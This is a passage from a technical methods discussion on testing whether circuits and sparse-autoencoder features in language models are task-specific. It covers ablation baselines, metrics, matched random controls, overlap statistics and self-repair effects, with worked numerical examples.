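This comparison is weak evidence about SAE latents, because Li and Subramani only set those to zero. In the same model, Marks and colleagues replaced latent activations with position-specific means when they had pairs of prompts, and with zeros when they had single texts. The two methods should differ little for latents that are usually off and more for latents that are active throughout a task. A study of latents should compare the methods directly, because the agreement found for neurons may not hold for latents.

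### Measuring the empty-set baseline

Faithfulness and the removal effect both divide by the difference between the full model's performance and the empty-set baseline. With Hanna and colleagues' counterfactual values, this baseline is the model's performance on the counterfactual prompt. Marks and colleagues instead replace every feature with its mean, so their baseline is the model's performance when it has information about the task but not about the particular prompt.

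These baselines can be far apart. Miller and colleagues retested a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation gave an accuracy of 33%, the same as random guessing. Substituting values from another athlete's prompt gave 0%, because those values pushed the model towards a particular wrong sport.

The same method can also give different baselines on different tasks. In Hanna and colleagues' agreement task, the counterfactual reverses the right answer, so the baseline should be clearly negative. In their version of IOI, the counterfactual replaces the second "John" with an unrelated name, such as "Bob". The metric compares "Mary" with "John", and either could now receive the milk, so the baseline should be close to zero. If an ablation leaves the model with no preference between the two answers, faithfulness would be 0.45 in the earlier agreement example but about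 0 on IOI. Equal scores on two tasks therefore don't necessarily mean equally good performance.

A small denominator causes more serious trouble. Suppose that removing set A lowers the metric by 0.03 on both agreement and a second task, and the full model scores 0.60 on both:

| | Agreement | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Empty-set baseline | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Denominator | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Removal effect | 0.03/1.10 = 0.03 | 0.03/0.10 = 0.30 |
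| Removal effect if the true loss is 0.01 or 0.05 | 0.01 or 0.05 | 0.10 or 0.50 |

The set looks ten times as important for the second task, and an error of 0.02 in the measured loss could change the conclusion there. An error in the baseline could change it too. Suppose keeping only set A gives 0.53 on the second task. With a baseline of 0.50, its faithfulness is 0.03/0.10 = 0.30. If the baseline is really 0.55, its faithfulness is −0.02/0.05 = −0.40.

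The denominator is small when the model can barely do a task, or when the baseline leaves most of the relevant information in place. Researchers should report the metric for the full model and the empty set on every task, and exclude tasks where the difference between the two is small compared with its uncertainty. They need to set this cutoff before looking at the cross-task scores, because otherwise they could drop the tasks that contradict their claim.

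The same problem can affect single prompts. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that process both images and text, calculates faithfulness for each prompt and then averages the ratios. Suppose a set recovers 4 of a possible 8 units on one prompt, and 0.3 of a possible 0.1 on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 3, which average 1.75. Dividing the total recovered by the total possible gives 4.3/8.1 = 0.53.

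Miller and colleagues consider the average of ratios more natural, but some of their prompts scored above 10,000%. The ratio of totals is much more stable. However, it gives more weight to prompts where the full model strongly prefers the right answer, so the spread across prompts is also worth reporting.

### Choosing the metric

The metric determines what counts as damage. Suppose the full model gives *are* a probability of 0.60 and *is* 0.10. After an ablation, these fall to 0.06 and 0.01, and most of the probability goes to words that make no sense in the sentence.

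- **Accuracy** falls only if one of those words is now the most likely.
- **The difference in probability** falls from 0.50 to 0.05, a loss of 90%.
- **The difference in logits**, the model's raw scores for the two words, doesn't change. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which is ln 6 = 1.79 both before and after.
- **KL divergence** measures how far the whole output distribution has moved, so it would be large here.

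The formula for KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{\text{ablated}}) = \sum_w p_{\text{full}}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{full}}(w)}{p_{\text{ablated}}(w)},$$

where the sum runs over every word $w$ that the model could produce next.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use the logit difference in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They follow earlier experiments that favoured it, but add that no metric is perfect. In a specificity test, the logit difference can miss general damage. If an ablation ruined the model's ability to produce English but left its preference for *are* over *is* intact, subject-verb agreement would appear unharmed. The probability difference would reveal the damage, but it would not show whether the model had lost the subject's number or the ability to finish a sentence.

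KL divergence has the opposite weakness. It rises when two equally suitable words swap probabilities, and also when an ablation *improves* the answer. It has no upper limit, and its typical size varies between tasks, so a KL of 0.2 may be more serious on one task than on another. Li and Janson used it to compare circuits within the same task, where this variation matters less.

Faithfulness is often used both to find parts that help performance and to find parts that affect it in either direction. Mueller and colleagues separate these purposes by calculating two scores over a range of circuit sizes. One increases with faithfulness, and the other measures the distance from 1, which penalizes a circuit that outperforms the full model. The distinction also matters in a removal test, because if a set helps on half of a task's prompts and hurts on the other half, the average loss can be zero even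 though the task depends heavily on the set. The average absolute change would reveal this dependence.

Metrics should also be consistent across tasks where possible. Hanna and colleagues used probabilities for agreement, category naming, the wug test and Greater-Than, and logits for their other tasks. Dividing by each task's range puts the scores on a common scale from empty set to full model, but a score of 0.1 can still mean different amounts of damage on different tasks. A reasonable combination is logit difference to measure the information the task requires, a metric such as KL divergence to measure general damage, and accuracy because it is easy to interpret.

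### What to do with the SAE's error

For SAE latents, researchers must also decide how to handle the error term, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. They can ablate it, treat it as a feature that may enter the set, freeze it at its clean value, or recalculate it during the ablated run.

Ablating all the errors damages the model before the test begins. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream error terms from their circuits, this severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform. Removing only the attention and MLP layer errors was less disruptive.

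Researchers can instead let important error terms into the set, as Marks and colleagues and later Arora and colleagues did. An error term in set A then keeps its information about task B's prompt, even if that information is unrelated to task A, and this can raise the set's faithfulness on B. Errors outside the set are ablated, so the empty-set baseline contains no clean errors and the denominator of the faithfulness score stays large.

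Freezing the errors at their clean values, as Li and Subramani did, can restore information that an earlier ablation removed. This is an inference from how the method works, not a measured result.

Suppose that there is an SAE on the residual stream after every layer, and that researchers ablate a latent in layer 5. At layer 6, the clean activation would have been $x = D(a) + e$, where $D(a)$ is the SAE's reconstruction from its latents $a$, and $e$ is the error. Because of the ablation, the activation is now $x' = D(a') + e'$. The frozen error replaces $e'$ with $e$, so the model continues with

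$$D(a') + e = x' + (e - e').$$

The term $e - e'$ is the part of the ablation's effect that the layer-6 SAE cannot express in its latents. The frozen error cancels it, and the same happens at layer 7 and every later layer. If each SAE expressed 80% of the remaining change, only $0.8^5$, or 33%, would be left after five layers. In a real model, the layers also amplify and transform the change, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

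This would usually make removal effects too small, but not equally for all sets. Features in early layers pass through more SAEs, so frozen errors can restore what was lost at more points. How much they restore may also depend on the task, because SAEs reproduce some kinds of text better than others. Frozen errors could therefore make a set look more or less specific than it is.

Leaving the errors at their clean values also raises the empty-set baseline, because the model still receives information about the clean prompt even when every latent is ablated. If this raised the baseline on agreement from −0.50 to 0.40, the denominator would shrink from 1.10 to 0.20, causing the instability described above.

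Frozen errors don't restore everything. In Li and Subramani's experiments, removing the addition latents reduced accuracy on addition to zero despite the frozen errors. Marks and colleagues also eliminated performance on verb agreement by ablating only a few features while leaving all the SAE errors in place. Information recovered through the errors is the most serious problem when removing a set has a small effect, because it may make the model seem not to need the set.

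Recalculating the error at each layer avoids the problem in a removal test. The researcher passes the current activation through the SAE, subtracts $f_i(x')\,v_i$ from the activation for each latent to be removed, and leaves the rest unchanged. Later SAEs then pass on the full effect of the ablation, including the part their latents cannot represent. Repeating the test this way takes little extra work, and a large increase in the removal effect would suggest that the frozen errors had masked part of the set's causal effect.

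## Comparing the set with random and matched control sets

Even with a sound empty-set baseline, researchers need to know how an arbitrary set of features would score in the same test, because removing almost any large set harms a model somewhat. Worse performance on a test task is therefore evidence that the task depends on the removed set only if removing a *control set* does less harm. Researchers choose a control set without regard to the task but match it to the tested set in size and other properties.

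### What removing any features costs

According to Li and Subramani, the basic reason for this general damage is that removing components reduces the network's capacity, whether or not the task uses them. Removing one feature also changes how strongly later layers detect the remaining ones, because feature directions in the residual stream are not all perpendicular. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size, so if an ablation shrinks the stream, the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. The values that replace the ablated activations can also disrupt the model.

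To measure this damage, Li and Subramani remove a random set of components from outside the tested set, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. They then define the *necessity* of a set $S$ as

$$\mathrm{necessity}(S) = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(\text{control removed}) - \mathrm{acc}(S\text{ removed})}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{full model})}.$$

They use it for a set's own task, but it works equally well for a test task. Here is an invented example in which removing set A costs the test task 12 points:

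| | Source task A | Test task B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the full model | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy without set A | 40% | 68% |
| Accuracy without the control set | 85% | 69% |
| Raw loss from removing set A | 50 points | 12 points |
| Necessity of set A | 45/90 = 0.50 | 1/80 = 0.01 |

Removing the control set also lowers B's score by 11 points, so almost all of B's loss from removing set A is general damage. The raw loss alone would make B seem moderately dependent on set A.

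The SAE results for Gemma-2-2B show that this can matter. Removing the addition latents reduced the model's accuracy on addition to zero, yet no latent set had a necessity above 0.75. Removing the random control latents must therefore have lowered addition accuracy by at least a quarter of its normal level. Removing another task's latents lowered it by little more than that on average, so much of addition's apparent dependence on them may be general damage, although the sets differ in size. Removing random neurons seems to have done less damage. One neuron set had a necessity of 1.03, which is possible only if removing its control set made the model slightly more accurate than it was when intact.

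An exact match is often impossible for heads and MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, EAP-IG ranked all 28 MLP blocks in the top 10% on addition prompts, so the addition set contains them all and leaves none for the control. The addition set for Gemma-2-2B contains nearly all of that model's MLP blocks. The controls must therefore have contained far fewer MLP blocks than the sets did. Losing nearly every MLP block is probably much worse for any task than losing the same number of heads, so the average necessity of 0.56 for these sets likely includes a lot of general damage. Other tasks' sets are a better comparison because they contain many of the same blocks, and the difference almost disappeared when they served as the controls.

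A control drawn from outside the set can match it exactly only if the set contains at most half of the available components of each type. Researchers should check this before they run the test and use a smaller set if necessary.

### Matching SAE latents

For SAE latents, matching the number is not enough, because two sets of 200 latents can change the model's activations by very different amounts. Within one layer, setting the latents in $S$ to zero changes the activation by

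$$\delta(x) = -\sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,v_i.$$

If the directions are roughly perpendicular, the average squared size of this change is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2 \approx \sum_{i \in S} p_i\,\overline{f_i^2}\,\|v_i\|^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ fires, $\overline{f_i^2}$ is its mean squared activation when it fires, and $\|v_i\|$ is the length of its direction, called the *decoder norm*. A latent that fires on 80% of tokens with an activation of 5 and a decoder norm of 1 contributes 0.8 × 25 = 20. One that fires on 1% of tokens with the same activation contributes 0.25, so it would take 80 of these to match the first.

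A good control set has the same number of latents as the tested set and matches it in firing frequency, activation size and decoder norm. Many SAEs fix the decoder norm at 1. If the norm varies, researchers can match the product of activation and norm instead, because that product is the size of the vector a latent adds to the SAE's output. They should also take each control latent from the same layer as the latent it replaces, because typical activation sizes differ between layers and a change in an earlier layer passes through more of the model.

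A control set drawn uniformly from all latents is too easy to beat, because intervening on it might do little harm simply because most of its latents are inactive. On any one prompt, only 2.5 to 7.3% of the latents that Li and Subramani inserted into Gemma-2-2B differed between the clean and counterfactual inputs. Their sets averaged 226 latents, and a uniform draw of that size would contain about 6 to 17 that differed. The tested set would contain at least 113 on an average prompt, because each of its members ranked among the most important latents on at least half of the prompts.

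Li and Subramani reduce this problem by drawing only from latents that received a score on at least one of the 1,000 selection prompts. This excludes latents that never respond to the task, but a latent that responds to just one of the prompts still qualifies. Suppose that 100,000 latents qualify and 20,000 of them receive a score on a typical prompt. A control of 226 latents would then contain about 45 that receive a score on a typical prompt, still well below 113. Hoang and colleagues use a stricter control, matched to their labelling latents in activity as well as number.

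Researchers need to match the controls to the feature set by activity on the prompts of the task they are scoring. A latent that fires constantly on verb agreement may never fire on addition, so each test task needs its own controls. If set A never fires on addition, its controls for addition will hardly fire either, and removing either will barely affect performance. This result is correct, since addition does not depend on a set that never fires on it. Controls matched on agreement prompts would instead show whether features that are equally active in agreement usually affect addition too.

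Matching the control set on estimated task effects too would be a mistake. The control features would then matter about as much as the tested ones, which would remove the difference the comparison is meant to measure.

Researchers can pair each latent in the tested set with a random latent from the same layer whose firing frequency and average activation are within, say, 20% of its own. They should draw partners from outside the tested set and use each partner only once. They should also compare the actual size of $\delta$ for the two sets, because latents that fire together may point in similar directions and produce a larger change than the formula predicts. Latents that fire on nearly every token may have no partner. Researchers can leave these out of both sets and test them separately, but they should report how many there were, because many tasks often depend on these latents.

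### Placing the tested set among its controls

A single control set can be misleading, because it may happen to include a feature that the model badly needs. It is better to draw many control sets, run each on the same prompts as the tested set, and see where the tested set falls among them. If $L_S$ is the loss from removing the tested set and $L_1, \dots, L_R$ are the losses from removing $R$ control sets, then

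$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : L_r \ge L_S\}}{R + 1}$$

estimates how often an arbitrary matched set would do at least as much damage. If none of 99 controls does, $p$ is 0.01.

The number of draws limits how small $p$ can be. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws, and 99 are enough for most single comparisons. Testing six sets on six tasks involves 36 comparisons, so if researchers divide the 0.05 threshold by 36 to correct for this, they need at least 719 draws per comparison. With 200 prompts, 99 draws take 19,800 runs of the model, far fewer than patching every latent separately. The $p$-value accounts only for chance in the choice of features, so researchers need a separate interval to account for chance in the choice of prompts.

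*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that compares circuits with random selections of the same size. The library tests the model with only the circuit or only a random selection kept. It reports a *z-score*, which is the circuit's score minus the mean score of the random selections, divided by the standard deviation of their scores.

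A z-score is easy to compare across tasks, but it can be misleading when most random sets are harmless and a few are very harmful, as may well happen in a removal test. Suppose that removing 95 of 99 control sets lowers performance by 1 point each, and removing each of the other four lowers it by 40. The mean drop is 2.6 points and the standard deviation is 7.7, so a tested set whose removal lowers performance by 20 points has a z-score of about 2.3. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a z-score at least this high is about 0.01. But four of the controls caused a larger drop than the tested set, so $p$ is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.05.

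CircuitKIT also divides the circuit's score by the control's. Seth and colleagues tested IOI and Greater-Than in six models. In five of the twelve cases, the circuit scored 1.2 to 7.2 times as high as the random selections. In the other seven, the random selections scored zero or below, so the ratio was meaningless. Seth and colleagues describe these cases as the strongest separation, but a circuit scoring 0.1 against a control scoring −0.1 would get the same label. Reporting the difference between the two scores on the faithfulness scale avoids this problem.

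These circuits were also very large. In Llama-3.2-1B, the IOI circuit contained 371 of the 528 heads and MLP blocks, or 70%. A random set of that size includes on average 70% of the circuit's components, so the control overlaps heavily with the circuit. In a keep-only test with sets this large, a small advantage over the control is weak evidence of how much the selected components matter.

### Controls that answer other questions

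A matched random set shows whether the features matter more than similar ones do. Other controls address different explanations for a high score:

| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Another task's set | Does it matter which task the features came from? |
| The features most active on the task | Did estimating causal effects improve on choosing active features? |
| The units with the largest weights | Would choosing influential units without looking at any task do as well? |
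| The same search for a nonsense task | Can the search produce a behaviour that the model doesn't have? |
| The same search on a model with random weights | Can the search succeed without anything the model learned? |

A feature set from another task is usually a stricter control than a random set, because its features affect performance on at least one task. If ablating a set harms the target task more than ablating random features does, but no more than ablating another task's set, the set probably consists of features that many tasks need.

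Choosing neurons by activation alone is also a demanding control, because it can select the few neurons with unusually large activations, whose removal harms every task. Removing the activation-based set may then damage the source task more than removing the tested set does. To show that the causal ranking was worthwhile, researchers need to find a larger gap between damage to the source task and damage to the other tasks for the tested set than for the activation-based set.

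Selecting components by weight magnitude ignores the task. Seth and colleagues studied how Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, refuses harmful requests. With only the refusal circuit intact, the refusal score was 1.71 times the score for a random selection, but only 1.44 times the score for a selection by weight magnitude. Large weights therefore explained some of the circuit's advantage over random components.

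Random controls can also show that an effect that looks task-specific is not. Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct further on yes/no questions, updating only the 30% of parameters that a circuit method ranked highest. They then measured perplexity on ordinary text, where a higher number means worse predictions. It was 11.05 before training, 12.0 to 14.1 after training the circuit parameters, 11.7 to 13.9 after training a random 30%, and 14.2 to 22.0 after training all parameters. Freezing most of the model protected its other abilities, and it hardly mattered which part was frozen. Without the random control, the results would have suggested that the circuit had confined the change to the task. The circuit parameters did not improve accuracy on the questions either. Across 16 combinations of method and model, accuracy was on average 0.001 lower with them than with random parameters.

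The last two controls in the table address a more basic worry that a search for features may create the behaviour it is meant to find. A search that tries many combinations can find parts that happen to produce the right answer when everything else is ablated, even if the full model never uses them that way. In a small transformer with mostly zero weights, a search found about 30 nodes that could perform a nonsense task with over 95% accuracy. The task was to predict "is" after a sentence about someone with a male name and "when" after one about someone with a female name. The real task, predicting "he" or "she", took only about 10 nodes. This difference in size is some reassurance, but the 30-node circuit would still look like an impressive discovery to anyone who didn't know the task was nonsense.

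This worry is greatest when researchers train a mask to maximise performance, as Mondorf and colleagues did. Ranking features by estimated effects gives the search less freedom, although trying many set sizes and thresholds restores some of it. Researchers can run a nonsense control by keeping the prompts, assigning wrong answers by a consistent rule, and repeating the whole selection. If the resulting set performs nearly as well at the same size, a high keep-only score for the real task is weak evidence about how the model does it.

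A model with random weights is a more extreme version of this control. Searches have found subnetworks that do well on vision tasks even in networks with random weights. The full random model can't do the task, so its faithfulness scale has almost no range, and researchers should compare raw accuracy instead. This control is of little use in a removal test, because removing features can't make a model worse at a task it already fails.

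For a removal test on latents, it makes more sense to randomise the SAE and leave the language model unchanged. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, built several such controls for SAEs trained on artificial data with known features. One control is an SAE with random weights and a firing threshold adjusted so that about as many latents are active as in the trained SAE. Another keeps the trained latents' activations but shuffles their directions.

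The shuffled version suggests a very closely matched control for an ablation. Researchers would subtract each tested latent's activation along the direction of another latent in the same layer, so the number of latents, layer, firing frequency and activation size would all stay the same. If this did as much damage as the real ablation, the particular directions would not matter. However, subtracting a feature that isn't present pushes it below zero, which may do more damage than removing one that is present.

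Chanin also gives a good reason to run such controls. Targeted Probe Perturbation is a benchmark score that resembles a specificity gap. The benchmark trains a small classifier for each of several categories, removes the latents that most affect one classifier, and subtracts the damage to the others from the damage to that one. When it removed 500 latents at a time, the score fell as SAEs for Gemma-2-2B received more training. A poorly trained SAE can therefore show a high contrast between tasks, so a high contrast alone doesn't show that the latents are meaningful.

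### When random parts also transfer

Random controls are just as important when the claim is that two tasks *share* features. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied whether a model's reports about its own preferences come from the same internal source as its choices. They trained adapters (small additions to a model's weight matrices) so that Qwen3-32B chose between products on behalf of a fictional character with hidden preferences. They then asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute, such as price or noise. All 64 adapters led to good choices, but only 32 led to accurate reports.

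For each adapter, Atkinson and colleagues ranked the matrices by their importance for one task, either choosing or reporting. They switched on only the top $k$ and ran the other task. Their score was the share of the adapter's effect that this recovered:

$$1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f \,\|\, f_k)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f \,\|\, f_0)},$$

where $f$ is the output with the full adapter, $f_k$ the output with $k$ matrices on, and $f_0$ the output with none. Adapters that gave accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover a given share than the others did.

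Randomly selected matrices also recovered some of the behaviour on the other task, and they recovered more in the accurate adapters. This makes the result weaker evidence than it first appears that the top-ranked matrices serve both tasks. Atkinson and colleagues take it as a sign that the accurate adapters share more of their weights between the two tasks in general. That fits their hypothesis, but it means that the transfer is partly a property of the whole adapter. Each adapter learned only one character's preferences and had little else to store, so it is also unsurprising that random parts carry relevant information. To show that the top-ranked matrices are especially shared, researchers would need to compare how far the ranked selection outperforms the random one in each group of adapters.

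### How much two sets overlap by chance

Overlap between feature sets needs a random baseline too. If researchers draw sets of $n_A$ and $n_B$ features independently from the same $N$ candidates, the number $k$ that they share follows a *hypergeometric distribution*:

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{n_A}{k}\binom{N - n_A}{n_B - k}}{\binom{N}{n_B}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[k] = \frac{n_A n_B}{N}.$$

In the five models that Hanna and colleagues studied, the circuit for agreement had 0.71% of the connections on average and the one for coloured objects had 3%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 0.02% of all connections (0.0071 × 0.03). Together they would contain 3.69%, so their overlap as a fraction of that total would be about 0.006. The median overlap between tasks was 0.11, and Hanna and colleagues report that nearly all the overlaps were significantly above chance by this standard.

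They also warn that significance depends on how one models a random circuit. The formula assumes that every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, two random sets of 24 components from all 234 would share 24 × 24/234 = 2.5 on average, or about 5% of the combined set. But EAP-IG selects almost only MLP blocks in this model, and two random sets of 24 from the 26 MLP blocks would share 22.2 on average, or 86% of the combined set. In the two Gemma models that Li and Subramani tested, the shared components made up 83% and 88% of the combined sets. That is far above chance by the first calculation but about what one would expect by the second, so this overlap is no evidence that the tasks share a mechanism.

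The same choice arises for latents. Two random sets of 226 would share 0.12 latents on average if they were drawn from all 425,984, but about 26 if they were drawn from 2,000 that are active on most prompts. Random sets should therefore be drawn from features that the selection method could plausibly have chosen for either task. Researchers can also compare the overlap with that of a third, unrelated task. Li and Subramani mention an earlier study in which the circuits for IOI and coloured objects shared 78% of their attention heads. The study interpreted this as a shared algorithm, but if an unrelated task's circuit contained most of the same heads, a simpler explanation would be that those heads are needed for almost every task.

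## What a very small score shows

Suppose removing set A barely lowers performance on task B, no more than removing a matched control set does. To tell whether the set is specific to task A, researchers also need to know how the same removal affects task A. If performance on task A drops a lot on the same scale, task A depends on the set and task B does not. If performance on task A barely drops either, the set has little measured causal effect, and the researchers don't yet know whether it is specific to anything.

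### The own-task score limits the contrast

Removing a set usually harms a task or leaves it unchanged. As long as it never improves performance, $R(A \text{ on } B)$ is at least zero, so

$$R(A \text{ on } A) - R(A \text{ on } B) \;\le\; R(A \text{ on } A).$$

A set with an own-task loss of 0.03 has a contrast of at most 0.03, even if it has no effect on any other task. The same limit applies to the specificity gap, which is the own-task loss minus an average of other losses.

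The ratio between two effects doesn't show how large they are. If removing a feature set lowers performance on task A by 0.03 and on task B by 0.004, the ratio is 7.5. It is also 7.5 for a set whose removal lowers performance by 0.75 on A and 0.10 on B. The model mostly fails at A without the second set, but does both tasks about as well as before without the first.

The ratio of two small numbers is also very imprecise. If every loss could be off by 0.005 in either direction, the ratio of 0.75 to 0.10 lies between 7.1 and 7.9. The ratio of 0.03 to 0.004 could be as low as 2.8, and it has no upper limit because the true loss on B could be zero.

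If removing the set improves performance on B, the contrast can exceed the own-task effect. With a loss of 0.03 on A and a gain of 0.10 on B, the contrast is 0.13, even though removing the set changes performance on B more than on A. It makes sense to report both scores next to any difference or ratio, and to count a large negative score as an effect on B.

### Two tasks where every score was near zero

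In Li and Subramani's test of SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B, the necessity of the task's own set was between 0.57 and 0.75 for addition, CopyColors and the two ARC tasks, but near zero for IOI and Boolean Logic. IOI and Boolean Logic also showed no specificity gap, and their results were the same with neurons, and with heads and MLP blocks.

On IOI, accuracy stayed at 100% without the 256 shared latents, but removing each prompt's own top tenth of latents lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. A fall of 12 nats leaves the name with a probability of at most six in a million, so accuracy almost certainly collapsed as well. Removing latents can therefore damage IOI, even though its score is near zero.

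The shared latents may encode the sentence template, which would fit how Li and Subramani built the set. A latent for "Frodo" can rank highly only on prompts that mention Frodo, so it will probably never rank highly on half of all prompts. On average, the shared latents made up only 22% of a prompt's top latents.

However, the two removals differ in three ways. Each prompt's own set is at least four times as large as the shared set. Li and Subramani also chose each prompt's set using the same prompt they then scored. Finally, they report log-probability for each prompt's own set but accuracy for the shared set, so removing the shared latents may have made the correct name less likely without dropping it from first place. A cleaner comparison would separately remove the shared 256 latents, each prompt's own top 256, and 256 others with similar activity, and report the log-probability for all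 three.

Boolean Logic scored near zero for a different reason. Gemma-2-2B did about as well as guessing, so ablation had no measurable skill to remove. Accuracy would fall if removing features made the model answer with something other than "true" or "false", but that would only show damage to the answer format. The Boolean Logic result is therefore hardly evidence about its feature set, unlike the IOI result, which is evidence that the 256 IOI latents have little effect on that task. Qwen3-4B would be a better model for testing Boolean Logic because it got 88% of the selection prompts right.

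These two tasks can also make other sets look specific. Removing the other tasks' latents left IOI accuracy roughly unchanged, but so did removing IOI's own latents. Until someone finds a set of a few hundred latents whose removal lowers IOI accuracy, high IOI accuracy without the addition latents is weak evidence that those latents are specific to addition relative to IOI.

Li and Subramani had the same difficulty when they tracked a small open model, OLMo-2-1B, through training. Accuracy on addition, CopyColors and the ARC tasks stayed near chance for most of training, so they found necessity hard to interpret. In the final phase, accuracy on CopyColors rose from 38% to 98%. Before that, researchers would have learned little from a near-zero score for the CopyColors set about which components the trained model would need.

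### When the test leaves the mechanism alone

The loss on B is exactly zero if no latent in the set ever fires there. Researchers can check this by counting the tokens in B on which each removed latent is active. If removing such a set has a large effect on A, that is about the clearest evidence of specificity a removal test can give, at least for prompts like those in the sample. If the effect on A is small, the set may just consist of latents the model rarely uses.

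A set that fires on only a few of B's prompts is easier to miss. Suppose it is inactive on 95% of the prompts, and removing it lowers performance by 0.40 on the other 5%. The average drop is 0.02, so researchers should also report the drop on the prompts where the set is active.

The latents may also have been ablated at the wrong tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues studied "task-execution" latents, which help the model carry out the task it has inferred from examples such as "hot → cold, big → small". About 90% of these latents' total activation was on the arrows and 6% on the answers, so removing them only at the answers would leave most of their activity in place. If a set is instead defined as "these latents on arrows", ablating it removes nothing from a prompt without arrows, so its score there will be zero even if the same latents matter at other tokens. Removing the latents at every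 token of both tasks would reveal either problem.

In a keep-only test, near-zero scores can mean that the set is too small to support any task. Marks and colleagues needed about 500 latents and error terms to retain half of Gemma-2-2B's performance on verb agreement. If researchers kept only the top 50, the model would probably fail at agreement, so its failure at arithmetic would not be evidence of specificity. Researchers can enlarge the set until the model can do the intended task with it, or they can remove the set instead, since removing a few essential features can be enough to make the model fail.

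### Backups that make up for the loss

Removing a set can also have a small effect because later parts of the model compensate, which is called *self-repair*. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated, and that late MLP layers normally lower the probability of the model's most likely next token.

The IOI mechanism in GPT-2 small shows how much this can hide. Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three. The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, or 11%, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum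 of their individual effects.

Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while freezing the backups at their normal outputs, so that the backups could not contribute more than usual. The preference for the right name then fell by a further 0.57, for a total loss of 0.85, three times the loss without freezing. Freezing is convenient in a specificity test because it leaves the backups' normal contribution in place. Researchers who remove the backups instead of freezing them should also test removing only the backups, to see how much of the damage comes from losing that normal contribution.

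Both checks require knowing which parts are the backups. A fully dormant backup looks the same in the intact model as a head that does nothing, so ordinary importance scores can't find it. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate $u$ twice, once with the primary set $S$ in place and once with it removed, and rank the candidates by

$$\mathrm{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ in place}),$$

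where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output. For a randomly chosen backup and a randomly chosen other head, this ranking puts the backup first 94% of the time. The best method that uses only the intact model does so 67% of the time.

The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The growth score correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve held-out cases, but the average rank correlation across all twelve was only 0.12. These experiments all used attention heads. It isn't known whether the method works as well for SAE latents, which are far more numerous.

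Part of self-repair may have nothing to do with backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, trace some of it to normalisation, which magnifies what remains when an ablation shrinks the residual stream. For a head with nothing after it except normalisation, the change in a word's logit is

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

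where $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose that the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.30 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.30 = −0.006. The head's whole contribution is gone, but the logit has hardly changed. A logit *difference* is less affected, because rescaling multiplies only the difference. If the difference is 2.57, the same rescaling restores just 0.05.

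Researchers can rule out this effect by holding the scaling factors at their original values during the ablated run. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough indication. Self-repair as a fraction of the direct effect is another ratio that is hard to interpret, because the values were often so extreme that Rushing and Nanda had to cap them at 0 and 100%.

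Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair on ordinary text is incomplete. For the same head, it varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They find the incompleteness somewhat reassuring, because a few components matter far more than the rest and their effects usually remain visible after partial compensation. Self-repair alone is therefore unlikely to explain near-zero scores on many different tasks, though it can hide most of an effect on a single narrow task, as it does with the name movers.

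### Reacting to the loss, or opposing the signal all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later parts of the model already oppose the signal in the intact model, rather than reacting to its ablation, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. Rushing and Nanda give a simple example. An early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later one that depends on it subtracts $0.7x$. Zeroing the first may also reduce the second's contribution to zero, in which case the logit falls by only $0.3x$.

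To test their claim, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the signal in these neurons, they varied its strength $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it does not distinguish true statements from false ones, and at −1 it is the signal for the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

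$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they contributed more to the right verdict as the signal weakened. If a unit switches on only when something is missing, its contribution should instead stay flat at first and then rise. The fitted lines also predicted contributions at signal strengths that Ahmad and colleagues had not used to fit them, with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range.

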